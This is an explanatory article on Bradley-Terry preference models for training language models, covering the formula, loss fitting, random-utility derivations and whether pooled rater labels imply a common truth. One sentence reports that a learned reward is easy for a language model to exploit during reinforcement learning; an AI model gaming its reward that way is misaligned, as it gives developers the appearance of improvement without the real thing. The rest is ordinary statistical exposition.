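# Bradley-Terry preference models: population-level and per-rater accounts of preference labels

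## Pairwise labels and the Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It uses the results of many two-way contests to give each item a numerical score, and the difference between two items' scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Sports statisticians use it to rank teams, and developers of language models use it to turn people's judgments about text into a training signal. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, the text a user types, and a person called a rater chooses the better one. The recorded choice is a label. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, on many such labels so that it can score any response to any prompt.

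In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better, a question with no answer key. Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour the first poem. That split could arise because each rater was unsure, because some raters made mistakes, or because 60 raters like neat rhymes and 40 don't. The poems' Bradley-Terry scores would be the same in each case, because they depend only on the count.

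### The formula

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, with scores r(a) and r(b), the model is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(a) leads from the first form to the second. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from an older notation in which each item has a positive strength p and wins with probability p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)). Writing p as e^r changes nothing of substance, but it lets scores take any value, including negative ones.

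The formula also runs backwards. The odds that a beats b, P/(1 − P), come to e^(r(a) − r(b)), so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

For the goldfish poems this gives ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent, a gap of 2.2 about 90 per cent and a gap of 4.6 about 99 per cent.

Testing the model takes at least three responses, because any percentage other than 0 or 100 for a single pair corresponds to some gap in scores. If a beats b in 60 per cent of labels and b beats c in 60 per cent, the two gaps add up to 0.81, so a must beat c in about 69 per cent (odds of 1.5 times 1.5, or 2.25 to 1). If a beat c only half the time, no three scores would fit all three percentages.

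The prediction depends only on the difference in score. Adding 10 to both poems' scores leaves the gap at 0.41 and the prediction at 60 per cent, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Doubling every score does change the prediction, to 69 per cent, so the unit is not arbitrary. Since labels normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction about those labels.

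Only the gap between two responses' scores bears on which one wins, so a score shouldn't be read as a grade. In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon for training a language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public sets of labelled pairs. In HH-RLHF, the responses that raters had chosen averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41, a gap of 4.18. In Arena Human Preference, the averages were 17.06 and 12.08, a gap of 4.98. The Amazon team warns that the scores share no zero across datasets, so these averages don't show that the chosen responses in HH-RLHF were worse than the rejected ones in Arena Human Preference.

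The gap also doesn't measure how strongly raters feel. If sixty raters mildly prefer the first poem and forty detest it, the gap is still 0.41. Raters often grade their preference on a scale (early work on Claude used eight points, from much better to much worse), but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert also recounts that Meta included a margin for strength of preference in Llama 2's training formula, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

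The formula has a long history outside machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item's performance varies from one comparison to the next along a bell curve, and that the higher performance wins. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It can be derived by replacing Thurstone's bell curve with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve for which the difference between two independent draws follows the sigmoid. R. Duncan Luce extended the rule in 1959 to choices among any number of options. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the sigmoid version's popularity to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. The choice of curve changes the size of the gap between two items. A 60 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 with the sigmoid,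 but 0.25 with Thurstone's curve when the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1.

### Fitting scores to labels

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. For one label the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$$

and training minimises its average over all the labels. This is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences in score, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

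For the goldfish pair, Δ is the first poem's score minus the second's. The sixty labels favouring the first poem contribute −ln σ(Δ) each and the forty favouring the second contribute −ln σ(−Δ), so the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ). Its slope is σ(Δ) − 0.6, so as Δ increases, the loss falls until the predicted probability σ(Δ) reaches 60 per cent, then rises. The minimum is therefore where the prediction equals the observed share, at a gap of 0.41. Because forty labels disagree with the majority, the loss there is still 0.673, only slightly below the 0.693 from a 50 per cent prediction.

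The loss needs the logarithm because, as Lambert points out, maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. For the goldfish pair, the average probability is 0.6σ(Δ) + 0.4(1 − σ(Δ)), which keeps growing as the score gap Δ widens. A network trained to maximise it would push the poems' scores apart without limit and end up predicting that everybody prefers the first. The logarithmic loss is lowest at σ(Δ) = 0.6, so training on it reproduces the 60/40 split in the labels.

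Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no record of which rater made the choice. When the labels come from many raters, the result is a pooled model, which gives each response a single score and is fitted to all the raters' labels at once.

### From tournaments to reward models

The Bradley-Terry model is best suited to cases with few contestants and many matches. A modern example is Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two language models, which are the contestants. Sun and colleagues cite a dataset of 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With this much data, each language model can have its own separate score, based only on the results of its comparisons.

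Reward modelling reverses these proportions. The contestants are individual responses, and each usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. One comparison is also too few to give a response a meaningful win rate, and a single win or loss, taken alone, is best fit by an infinite gap between the two scores. The reward model must also score responses that no rater has seen.

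Sports analysts face a milder form of the same problem when a new team joins a league, so they predict the team's strength from known facts such as its funding or line-up. Springall extended the Bradley-Terry model to do this in 1973 by making the score a weighted sum of features. A reward model does the same with features that a language model has already learned. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and attach a single linear layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. They commonly train for only one pass through the labels, because further passes lead to overfitting.

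In a tournament, anyone can count the 60 per cent, but the reward model infers it from other pairs. If tidy rhyming poems beat looser ones in about 60 per cent of comparisons across the training data, the network will tend to give such a pair a gap near 0.41, even if the pair itself received one label or none. Those comparisons involve different prompts, different responses and usually different people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts this reliance on similar examples as a weakness, since a label records which response won but not which of its qualities decided the result.

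There is some theoretical support for the borrowing. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in a network's predicted probabilities shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, provided that the true score is a sufficiently smooth function of the features and that training comes close to the best available fit. The proof assumes that a true score exists and generates the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, so it addresses the worry about sparse data but leaves open whether the formula describes raters well.

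The same authors doubt that the formula is necessary. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order, which stays the same under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher, so they propose training an ordinary classifier instead. That argument is convincing for picking the best response but weaker for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

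### How training uses the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure for which developers first built these reward models. Lambert breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect labels and train a reward model on them, then adjust the language model so that its own responses earn higher scores. The last step carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In symbols, training looks for the language model π that maximises

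$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y a response that π writes to it, and π_ref a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for responses have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. The arbitrary constant in the scores drops out, since adding it for a given prompt raises the reward of every response equally. The gaps do not drop out. A change that raises the average score by 0.41 is worth making if it adds less than 0.41 to the penalty. A number that began as a rate of agreement among raters thus serves as an amount of improvement.

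Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) summarises it. The loss is the one above, but β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) replaces the score, so a response scores highly if the trained model is more likely to write it than the frozen copy is. DPO still builds the Bradley-Terry assumption into the language model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it therefore inherits any difficulties that arise from pooling people who disagree.

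### How standard the model still is

General accounts published in 2026 still treat the Bradley-Terry reward model as the default. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert calls it the canonical implementation and writes that most preference tuning relies on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also presents it as the standard architecture. Recent training work uses it too. Chang and colleagues, for example, finish their eight-stage recipe with reinforcement learning against an openly available Bradley-Terry reward model. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses, that stage raised the win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. They ran it last because a learned reward is easy for the language model to exploit, and they describe the scores as noisy.

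Several developers of large open-weight models have moved away from the Bradley-Terry formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in words about a response before grading it. The training data was built around written criteria. NVIDIA also used a generative reward model for RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the choice by citing research in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining fixed rules with outcome reward models and generative ones.

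Lambert, however, finds that generative models tend to score lower than conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. Both claims may be right, since predicting the labels on a fixed set of pairs is a different task from giving reliable scores while a language model is being optimised against them. The practices of the leading closed laboratories are harder to determine, and even for published systems the documentation is often partial, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The pooled Bradley-Terry model is probably still the reference method and still in use, but no longer the automatic choice at the largest scale.

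Generative reward models do not settle the question about the goldfish poems. NVIDIA trained its model partly on HelpSteer3 and Arena comparisons, and the training reward depends on how the model's ranking of two responses compares with a "ground-truth" ranking. When sixty raters choose one poem and forty choose the other, someone has to decide which ranking counts as the ground truth.

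## Three explanations of why labels disagree

The 60/40 split over the two goldfish poems could come from raters wavering, making errors or having different tastes. Whether there is a ground truth about the poems depends on which explanation is right. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all three because each amounts to a fixed score plus noise.

### From noisy utility to the formula

Economists call this kind of model a random utility model. Each option has a utility, which is how much it is worth to the person choosing, and the person picks the option with the higher utility. Utility has a fixed part r and a random part ε:

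$$U(a) = r(a) + \varepsilon(a), \qquad U(b) = r(b) + \varepsilon(b)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula follows if ε(a) and ε(b) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

Write Δ for r(a) − r(b), and suppose that ε(a) happens to equal t. Then a wins if ε(b) falls below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))). To get the overall probability, average this over all values of t, weighting each by its Gumbel density, e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)):

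$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\, \exp\!\left(-e^{-t}(1 + e^{-\Delta})\right) dt$$

Substituting s = e^(−t) leaves a simple exponential:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \int_{0}^{\infty} e^{-s(1 + e^{-\Delta})}\, ds = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \sigma(\Delta)$$

*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) also gives the converse. If the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only the Gumbel (which McFadden calls the Weibull) produces Luce's rule for choices among any number of options. For a single pair, it is enough that the difference between the noise terms follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose cumulative probability is the sigmoid. The standard deviation of that difference is about 1.8, so the poems' gap of 0.41 is small compared with the noise.

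### What the noise stands for

Nothing in the derivation depends on what ε is. Once it has a meaning, though, the score acquires one too.

If raters waver, ε reflects a passing mood or lapse of attention and changes each time someone reads the poems. The score r is then a poem's usual worth to the rater. In the simplest version, all raters are alike, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first poem each time.

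If raters err about a common value, r is how good the poem actually is and ε is a rater's misjudgement of it. In that case, the first poem is better, and the forty who chose the second were wrong. The 60/40 split reflects how hard the difference is to see.

If tastes differ, each rater's ε is fixed, and the only randomness is in which rater gets the pair. U is then the rater's own utility, and r is the centre of the population's utilities, which may not match any one rater's. In a retrospective on his work in Access Magazine, McFadden describes a tipping point in the distribution of tastes at which people switch from one option to another. For the poems, the tipping point is a rater whose taste favours the second by 0.41 more than the population's centre does. The 40 per cent whose tastes lean further that way choose the second poem.

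Suppose a rater who chose the second poem today sees the same pair tomorrow. If raters waver, the chance of a switch to the first is 60 per cent, and if tastes differ it is zero. If raters err, the chance depends on the kind of error, because a slip of attention may not recur but a misunderstanding of the instructions probably will. The wavering explanation attributes the randomness to occasions, and the differing-tastes explanation attributes it to people. The error explanation is compatible with either and adds a standard of correctness.

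The size of the noise also matters, because it sets the unit of the scores. If the noise halved while the fixed part of utility stayed the same, 69 per cent of labels would favour the first poem and the fitted gap would double to 0.81. Steadier raters, better-trained raters or a population with more uniform tastes could each produce that change. Reinforcement learning weighs score gaps against a penalty for drifting from the original model, so training on the new scores would push a language model harder towards the first poem, even though the poem's typical worth had not changed.

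The noise can also vary from one response to another. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability as

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\sqrt{(v(a)^2 + v(b)^2)/2}}\right)$$

where v is the variation in people's evaluations of a response. With v equal to 2 for both poems, it takes a gap of 0.81 to produce the 60 per cent that a gap of 0.41 produces when v is 1. Common practice sets every v to 1. Sun likens the result to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker, since some prompts are intrinsically harder to judge than others. Sun's raters form estimates centred on a response's "real" score, so v measures difficulty. Had the same formula described people with different tastes, v would measure how divisive a response is.

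### Thurstone's normal curve

Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure with a different noise distribution. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, was interested in things like lifted weights, handwriting and children's drawings. He declined to say what an observer's fluctuating reaction to a specimen consisted of, since the law didn't depend on it. In modern notation the law is

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

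where S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ the spreads of the reactions, and ρ the correlation between them. The quantity x₁₂ is the observed percentage converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 60 per cent becomes about 0.25. In the simplest case the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero. The gap between the poems is then 1.41 times 0.25, or about 0.36 in units of one poem's spread.

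For most comparisons, the choice between the normal and the logistic curve hardly matters. If a beats b and b beats c 60 per cent of the time each, both curves predict that a beats c 69 per cent of the time. The predictions differ more when the contests are lopsided. If both win rates are 90 per cent, the logistic curve gives 98.8 per cent for a over c and the normal curve gives 99.5 per cent, so the logistic model predicts more than twice as many upsets.

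Thurstone's Case I concerns one observer who judges the same pair many times, and his Case II concerns a group whose members each judge a pair once. He had to assume a normal curve only for the group, because he defined the scale so that a single observer's fluctuations follow one. He thought the assumption was safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimen. Raters who disagree about rhyme are split in this way, which puts the pooled formula itself in doubt.

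He also saw that a generous mood can make both specimens look better than usual. The two reactions are then positively correlated, and whatever they share cancels out of the comparison. The same issue arises in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which builds on Charles Manski's 1977 work on random utility. Its reward model gives each response a probability distribution over quality ratings, and one response beats another if a draw from its distribution is higher. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of fixed shape. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and treats one with several peaks as a way to capture disagreement between raters.

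The second interpretation is awkward, however, because the draws for the two responses are independent. Suppose half the raters are generous and grade two poems 9 and 8, while the other half are harsh and grade them 4 and 3, so every rater prefers the first poem. Independent draws would, a quarter of the time, compare a harsh rater's 4 for the first poem with a generous rater's 8 for the second, so the predicted win rate would be 75 per cent. A network trained on the labels could still learn to predict 100 per cent, but its distributions would no longer match those of the raters' grades.

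### Variation within a person or between people

Economists first took up probabilistic choice to describe individuals. According to *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of the idea, they began modelling unstable consumer behaviour in the 1930s and pursued it seriously in the 1950s. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start from the observation that a person given the same options does not always make the same choice, even when all the relevant circumstances seem the same.

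Marschak was just as clear about this in his work on random utility. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, quotes his 1960 statement that, unless he specified otherwise, every concept in his paper belonged to "a single given person". Batley illustrates the idea with someone who chooses among three options on five occasions. Two of the options always have utilities of 2 and 3, while the third has a utility of 1 on three occasions and 4 on the other two. The person picks the option with the highest utility every time, so this one person's choices split 60/40 between the option with a utility of 3 and the variable one.

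Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, stated the theory in its general form, using rankings. Three poems can be ranked in six orders, and a random utility model assigns a probability to each order. The probability that one poem beats another is the sum of the probabilities of the orders that rank it higher. Each order's probability could be the share of time that one changeable rater holds it, or the share of a population that holds it permanently.

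Luce (1959) instead put a condition directly on the choice probabilities, requiring that the odds between two options stay the same when other options become available. Block and Marschak proved that any probabilities satisfying this condition could come from some random utility model. The condition applies only to the probabilities, so it can't by itself show whether they describe one person or a population.

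McFadden applied the model to a population instead of a single person. He points out that one subject who draws a new utility function for every choice is "formally equivalent" to an experimenter who draws people at random, each with a fixed utility function, and offers each of them a single choice. The second version appealed to him because everyone in it behaves consistently, as the standard economic theory of rational choice requires. Batley gives a more practical motive, which is that applied economists were interested in markets and had data on them. He considers the change fairly innocuous as theory, but says it made possible forty years of intensive application.

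If each rater labels one pair once, wavering and differing tastes yield exactly the same percentages. They may produce different data when one rater gives several labels, because stable tastes would make those labels correlated. Actual labelling data can therefore separate the explanations only if it includes several labels from the same rater.

The two kinds of variation can occur together. McFadden's survey includes a model in which people differ in how much they value particular features, and a random term covers everything else. In his example, subjects choosing between a bicycle and a pony are divided by taste, since some people like animals and others like machines. When the choice is between two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, the differences in taste largely cancel, and the random term has more influence. Similarly, raters might split over a rhyming poem and a free-verse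 one because they have different, stable tastes, and over two very similar rhyming poems because each rater is undecided.

### The three assumptions of Sun, Shen and Ton

The early papers on RLHF adopted the Bradley-Terry formula without explaining where the randomness in labels was supposed to come from. Sun and colleagues fill that gap with three assumptions:

- **Deterministic oracle utility.** Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed utility r(x, y).
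- **Deterministic comparisons.** Rater A has a bias b(x, y, A) towards each response, and chooses y₁ over y₂ exactly when r(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁, A) is greater than r(x, y₂) + b(x, y₂, A).
- **Logistic differences.** The difference in bias, b(x, y₁, A) − b(x, y₂, A), follows the standard logistic distribution, independently and identically for all prompts and responses.

The Bradley-Terry formula follows immediately. The third assumption can hold for three responses. If the biases are independent Gumbel draws with the same scale, every difference between two of them is logistic, as in the derivation above. The difference between the first and third biases is the sum of the two intermediate differences, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. But Sun and colleagues point out that the two intermediate differences are not independent, since both involve the middle response.

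A more serious difficulty is that they write the logistic law as conditional on the rater:

$$P\big(b(x, y_1, A) - b(x, y_2, A) \le t \mid A\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Under the second assumption, however, the rater's identity determines the choice. Suppose A's bias towards the second goldfish poem is 1 greater than towards the first. The first poem's utility is only 0.41 higher, so A chooses the second every time. For this rater and pair, the difference in bias is fixed at −1. The probability that it is at most t is therefore 0 for t below −1 and 1 for t at or above −1, which is a step rather than an S-shaped curve.

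Removing the condition on A fixes the argument. The probability is then over raters, so the logistic curve describes how bias varies across a population. Sun and colleagues likewise introduce their assumptions with a randomly sampled annotator. The result is the explanation by differing tastes, with "bias" meaning taste.

We can also keep the condition and let the probability range over prompts and responses. A's choice on each pair is still fixed, but across many pairs A's biases vary like independent draws from a logistic distribution. A's choice on one pair therefore doesn't help predict A's bias on another, which rules out a rater who consistently favours rhyme. The population version has the same consequence if its independence assumption covers all the pairs that one rater labels.

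The bias may also change between occasions, so that "A" stands for a rater in a particular state of mind. This is the explanation by wavering, in which the person alone no longer determines the choice. Sun and colleagues themselves note that the same model follows from fixed scores and randomness in the comparison.

The population version is the most natural reading of their text, but all of these repairs give the same probability for a label when a rater, pair or occasion is drawn at random, so the notation needs correcting more than the formula does.

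### Whether the formula implies a common truth

The words "oracle" and "bias" suggest a correct answer from which raters depart. Some researchers hold that the model itself assumes such an answer. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, writes that assuming a random utility model implies that people share a common, unobservable ground truth, of which their comparisons are noisy estimates. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), including Micha, make a weaker claim in a longer paper of the same title, where they call maximum likelihood estimation "in line with" a body of work that assumes such a truth. In both papers, the researchers object that people can legitimately disagree because their values or priorities differ.

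The stronger claim is false. Suppose each rater has a fixed utility for each poem, the sum of a population-wide score and a personal Gumbel-distributed taste, with tastes independent across raters and poems. The Bradley-Terry formula then holds exactly for labels from randomly chosen raters. If 60 per cent of the population prefers the first poem, such a label favours it with probability 0.6. But the raters are not estimating the population-wide score. It is an average of what different people want, so a rater who departs from it has not made a mistake.

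Random utility models in general don't require a common ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three poems a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Drawing a rater at random is a random utility model in Block and Marschak's sense, because it assigns probabilities to rankings. Two thirds of these raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, so there is no shared order for the labels to estimate. The Bradley-Terry formula excludes this case by requiring that the percentages fit a single scale, which is a much weaker condition than a common truth.

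The model that Ge and colleagues use for real disagreement is another counterexample. Each person has a private list of weights, and a response's reward for that person is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by the matching weight. Suppose the first goldfish poem scores 3 for rhyme and 1 for originality, and the second scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 2 for rhyme and 1 for originality gives the poems 7 and 4, and prefers the first. Someone with weights of −1 and 1 gives them −2 and 1, and prefers the second. Drawing one of these people at random again gives a random utility model, essentially McFadden's without the extra noise term.

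To conclude that there is a common truth, we must also assume that r is what raters are trying to report. That assumption is plausible when they judge which of two answers gets a date right, and much less so when they compare poems. Micha's sentence may work better as a description of how developers use the fitted score, as if it were the right answer, than as a consequence of the model. Ge and colleagues' argument against pooled Bradley-Terry models doesn't depend on the stronger claim, since it concerns how the fitted scores combine people's rankings.

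The Bradley-Terry formula can fit the labels whether or not there is a common truth behind them, so a good fit is not evidence that one exists, and real differences in taste do not count against the formula. A developer could find that the model predicts the goldfish labels perfectly and still have no reason to think that the forty raters were wrong.

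## Labels as draws from one fixed population distribution

A developer who only wants to predict labels doesn't need to know why people disagree, only how often they choose one response over another. The population account therefore gives each pair of responses a single probability that one beats the other, and treats every label as an independent draw with that probability. The goldfish labels are then like 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

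Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out the process exactly. Each of n raters has personal scores for the responses and chooses a over b with a personal Bradley-Terry probability pᵢ. For every comparison, a random draw selects one rater, with equal chances for all, and that rater makes one choice. The probability that the label favours a is therefore the raters' average:

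$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Very different populations can have the same average probability of choosing the first poem. The average is 0.6 if 60 per cent of raters always choose the first poem and the rest always choose the second, if every rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first, or if half the raters have a 90 per cent chance and the other half a 30 per cent chance. In each case, the number of labels for the first poem in a batch of 100 varies around 60 with a standard deviation of about 5.

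Labels behave like independent draws only if the same rater can be drawn more than once or the population is much larger than the sample. If the developer asks each of the 100 raters exactly once, and their tastes are fixed, the count is exactly 60 every time.

### What the account requires

The average preference is defined only once someone specifies which raters belong to the population. The sampling rule determines how much each rater counts. Suppose 60 raters who always choose the rhyming poem each label 5 pairs of rhyming and unrhymed poems, while 40 who always choose the unrhymed poem each label 15. Rhyming poems win 300 of the 900 labels, or a third, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer them.

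The probability must also stay the same during labelling. If new instructions halfway through a project lower the first poem's share from 70 to 50 per cent, its share over the whole project is 60 per cent, which matches neither period.

Finally, it must make no difference who gave which label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, as independence across pairs with "no annotator effects". Strictly, the formula gives only the probability of a single label and doesn't specify how two labels are related. The independence assumption comes from the training loss, which adds a term for each label as if each were a separate piece of evidence.

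Suppose ten raters with fixed views on rhyme each label ten pairs of rhyming and unrhymed poems, so that the 100 labels reflect only ten opinions. If 60 per cent of the population likes rhyme, the share of labels favouring it has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 independent labels. The share is still right on average, but a developer who treats the labels as independent will think it about three times as precise as it is.

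### Anonymous labels and labels grouped by rater

A sequence of labels is exchangeable if every reordering of the same outcomes is equally probable, so it doesn't matter which rater gave which label. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence of binary outcomes behaves like independent draws with a single probability, which may itself be unknown. Anyone who regards the labels for a pair as exchangeable must therefore treat them as the population account does.

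Suppose Ann and Bob each judge the goldfish poems twice. In one record, Ann chooses the first poem both times and Bob chooses the second both times. In another, each chooses the first poem and then the second. Both records contain two votes for each poem. If the labels are independent draws with a 0.6 probability of choosing the first poem, each record has a probability of 0.6² × 0.4², or about 0.06.

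If Ann and Bob instead have fixed tastes and come from a population in which 60 per cent prefer the first poem, the record in which neither changes their mind has probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The record in which both switch is impossible. The labels are no longer exchangeable, because swapping one of Ann's labels with one of Bob's changes the probability of the record.

De Finetti's weaker notion of partial exchangeability covers this case. Swapping two labels from the same rater leaves the joint probability of the labels unchanged, but swapping labels between raters can change it. Each rater then has a personal probability of choosing the first poem. If the raters are also interchangeable, these probabilities are draws from a common distribution, and the population account keeps only the mean of that distribution.

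Labels grouped by rater also contain information about the spread of that distribution. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that even unlimited anonymous labels determine only the average preference for a pair, not how much of the disagreement would persist if the same raters chose again. If every rater gives only one label, the population account describes the labels completely.

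### Whose population it is

Developers often want to know about a larger group than the one they sample. Procaccia and colleagues describe the goal of RLHF as finding a reward function that fits the values of the general population, but the population in their model is a set of annotators. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, write that a high score suggests that labellers prefer a response, "thereby presumably representing the broader human population". That last step is an assumption, because hired raters, users of a product and the general public are different populations, and the percentage who prefer a given response in a pair can differ between them.

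Suppose 70 per cent of people under 40 prefer the first goldfish poem, compared with 40 per cent of older people. If two thirds of the hired raters are under 40, the first poem gets 60 per cent of the labels. In a public that is half under 40, it would get 55 per cent, and the score gap would shrink from 0.41 to 0.20. A developer who recorded ages could correct for this by giving the older raters' labels more weight. With anonymous labels, the developer could not make this correction, and collecting more labels from the same source would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

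Two datasets give some evidence of how much the choice of hired raters matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. On MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the figure was 8.5 per cent between the benchmark's own authors and outside experts.

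These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because with only two raters in each group some would occur by chance. If all four raters came from one population that split 80/20 on every pair, the groups would still pick opposite winners in about 11 per cent of the cases where each was unanimous. Jha reports that the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time, and concludes that the dataset's assumption of no variation within a group is false. This disagreement rules out raters who always agree, but not interchangeable ones, since two independent draws from an evenly split population also disagree half the time.

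A better test is whether a third party agrees more often with one group than the other, which shouldn't happen if both are samples from the same population. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict in both response orders, each model agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Over all pairs, the gap was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the confidence interval reached zero for two of the three models. The two groups probably differ, either in taste or in how consistently they apply it, but the difference looks modest.

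Overall rankings can hide such differences. MultiPref's responses came from six language models, and both groups of raters ranked those models in the same order. Jha conjectures, but does not test, that the choice of raters would affect a reward model more than it affects the rankings, because a reward model trains on individual labels rather than totals. All of these raters were hired or recruited, so the comparison doesn't show how far either group differs from users or the public.

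### What the Bradley-Terry formula adds

So far, each pair of responses has its own probability, unrelated to the others. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so a population has 45 probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, ten scores, one per response, determine all 45.

The derivation of the formula for raters with different tastes assumed independent Gumbel-distributed terms. Under this assumption, knowing how much a rater likes one response doesn't help predict how much they like any other, so the derivation excludes raters who consistently like rhyme.

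Consider two rhyming poems, R1 and R2, and an unrhymed poem, F. Half the population always chooses either rhyming poem over F, and the other half always chooses F, so each rhyming poem beats F in 50 per cent of labels. Everyone picks R1 over R2 60 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, R1's tie with F means that their scores are equal, and R1's 60 per cent win rate over R2 means that R2 scores 0.41 lower than both. The model therefore predicts that R2 beats F only 40 per cent of the time. The prediction fails because anyone who prefers R1 to F always prefers R2 to F as well.

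### A mixture of Bradley-Terry raters

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a population of raters need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula even if each rater follows it with personal scores. They also point out that Luce's theory of choice concerned individuals.

A simple case shows why. Half the raters score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0. The other half are indifferent and choose at random, which is also a Bradley-Terry model, with equal scores. The raters with opinions choose A over B 88 per cent of the time, B over C 88 per cent and A over C 98 per cent. Averaging each of these with 50 per cent gives the population's figures:

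$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = 0.69, \qquad P(B \text{ beats } C) = 0.69, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } C) = 0.74$$

A share of 69 per cent corresponds to a score gap of 0.80. Two such gaps add up to 1.60, so Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 83 per cent of the time, which is nine points above the true share. The true share can't exceed 75 per cent, however strongly the opinionated half feels, because the indifferent half always splits evenly, and adding score gaps doesn't account for this limit.

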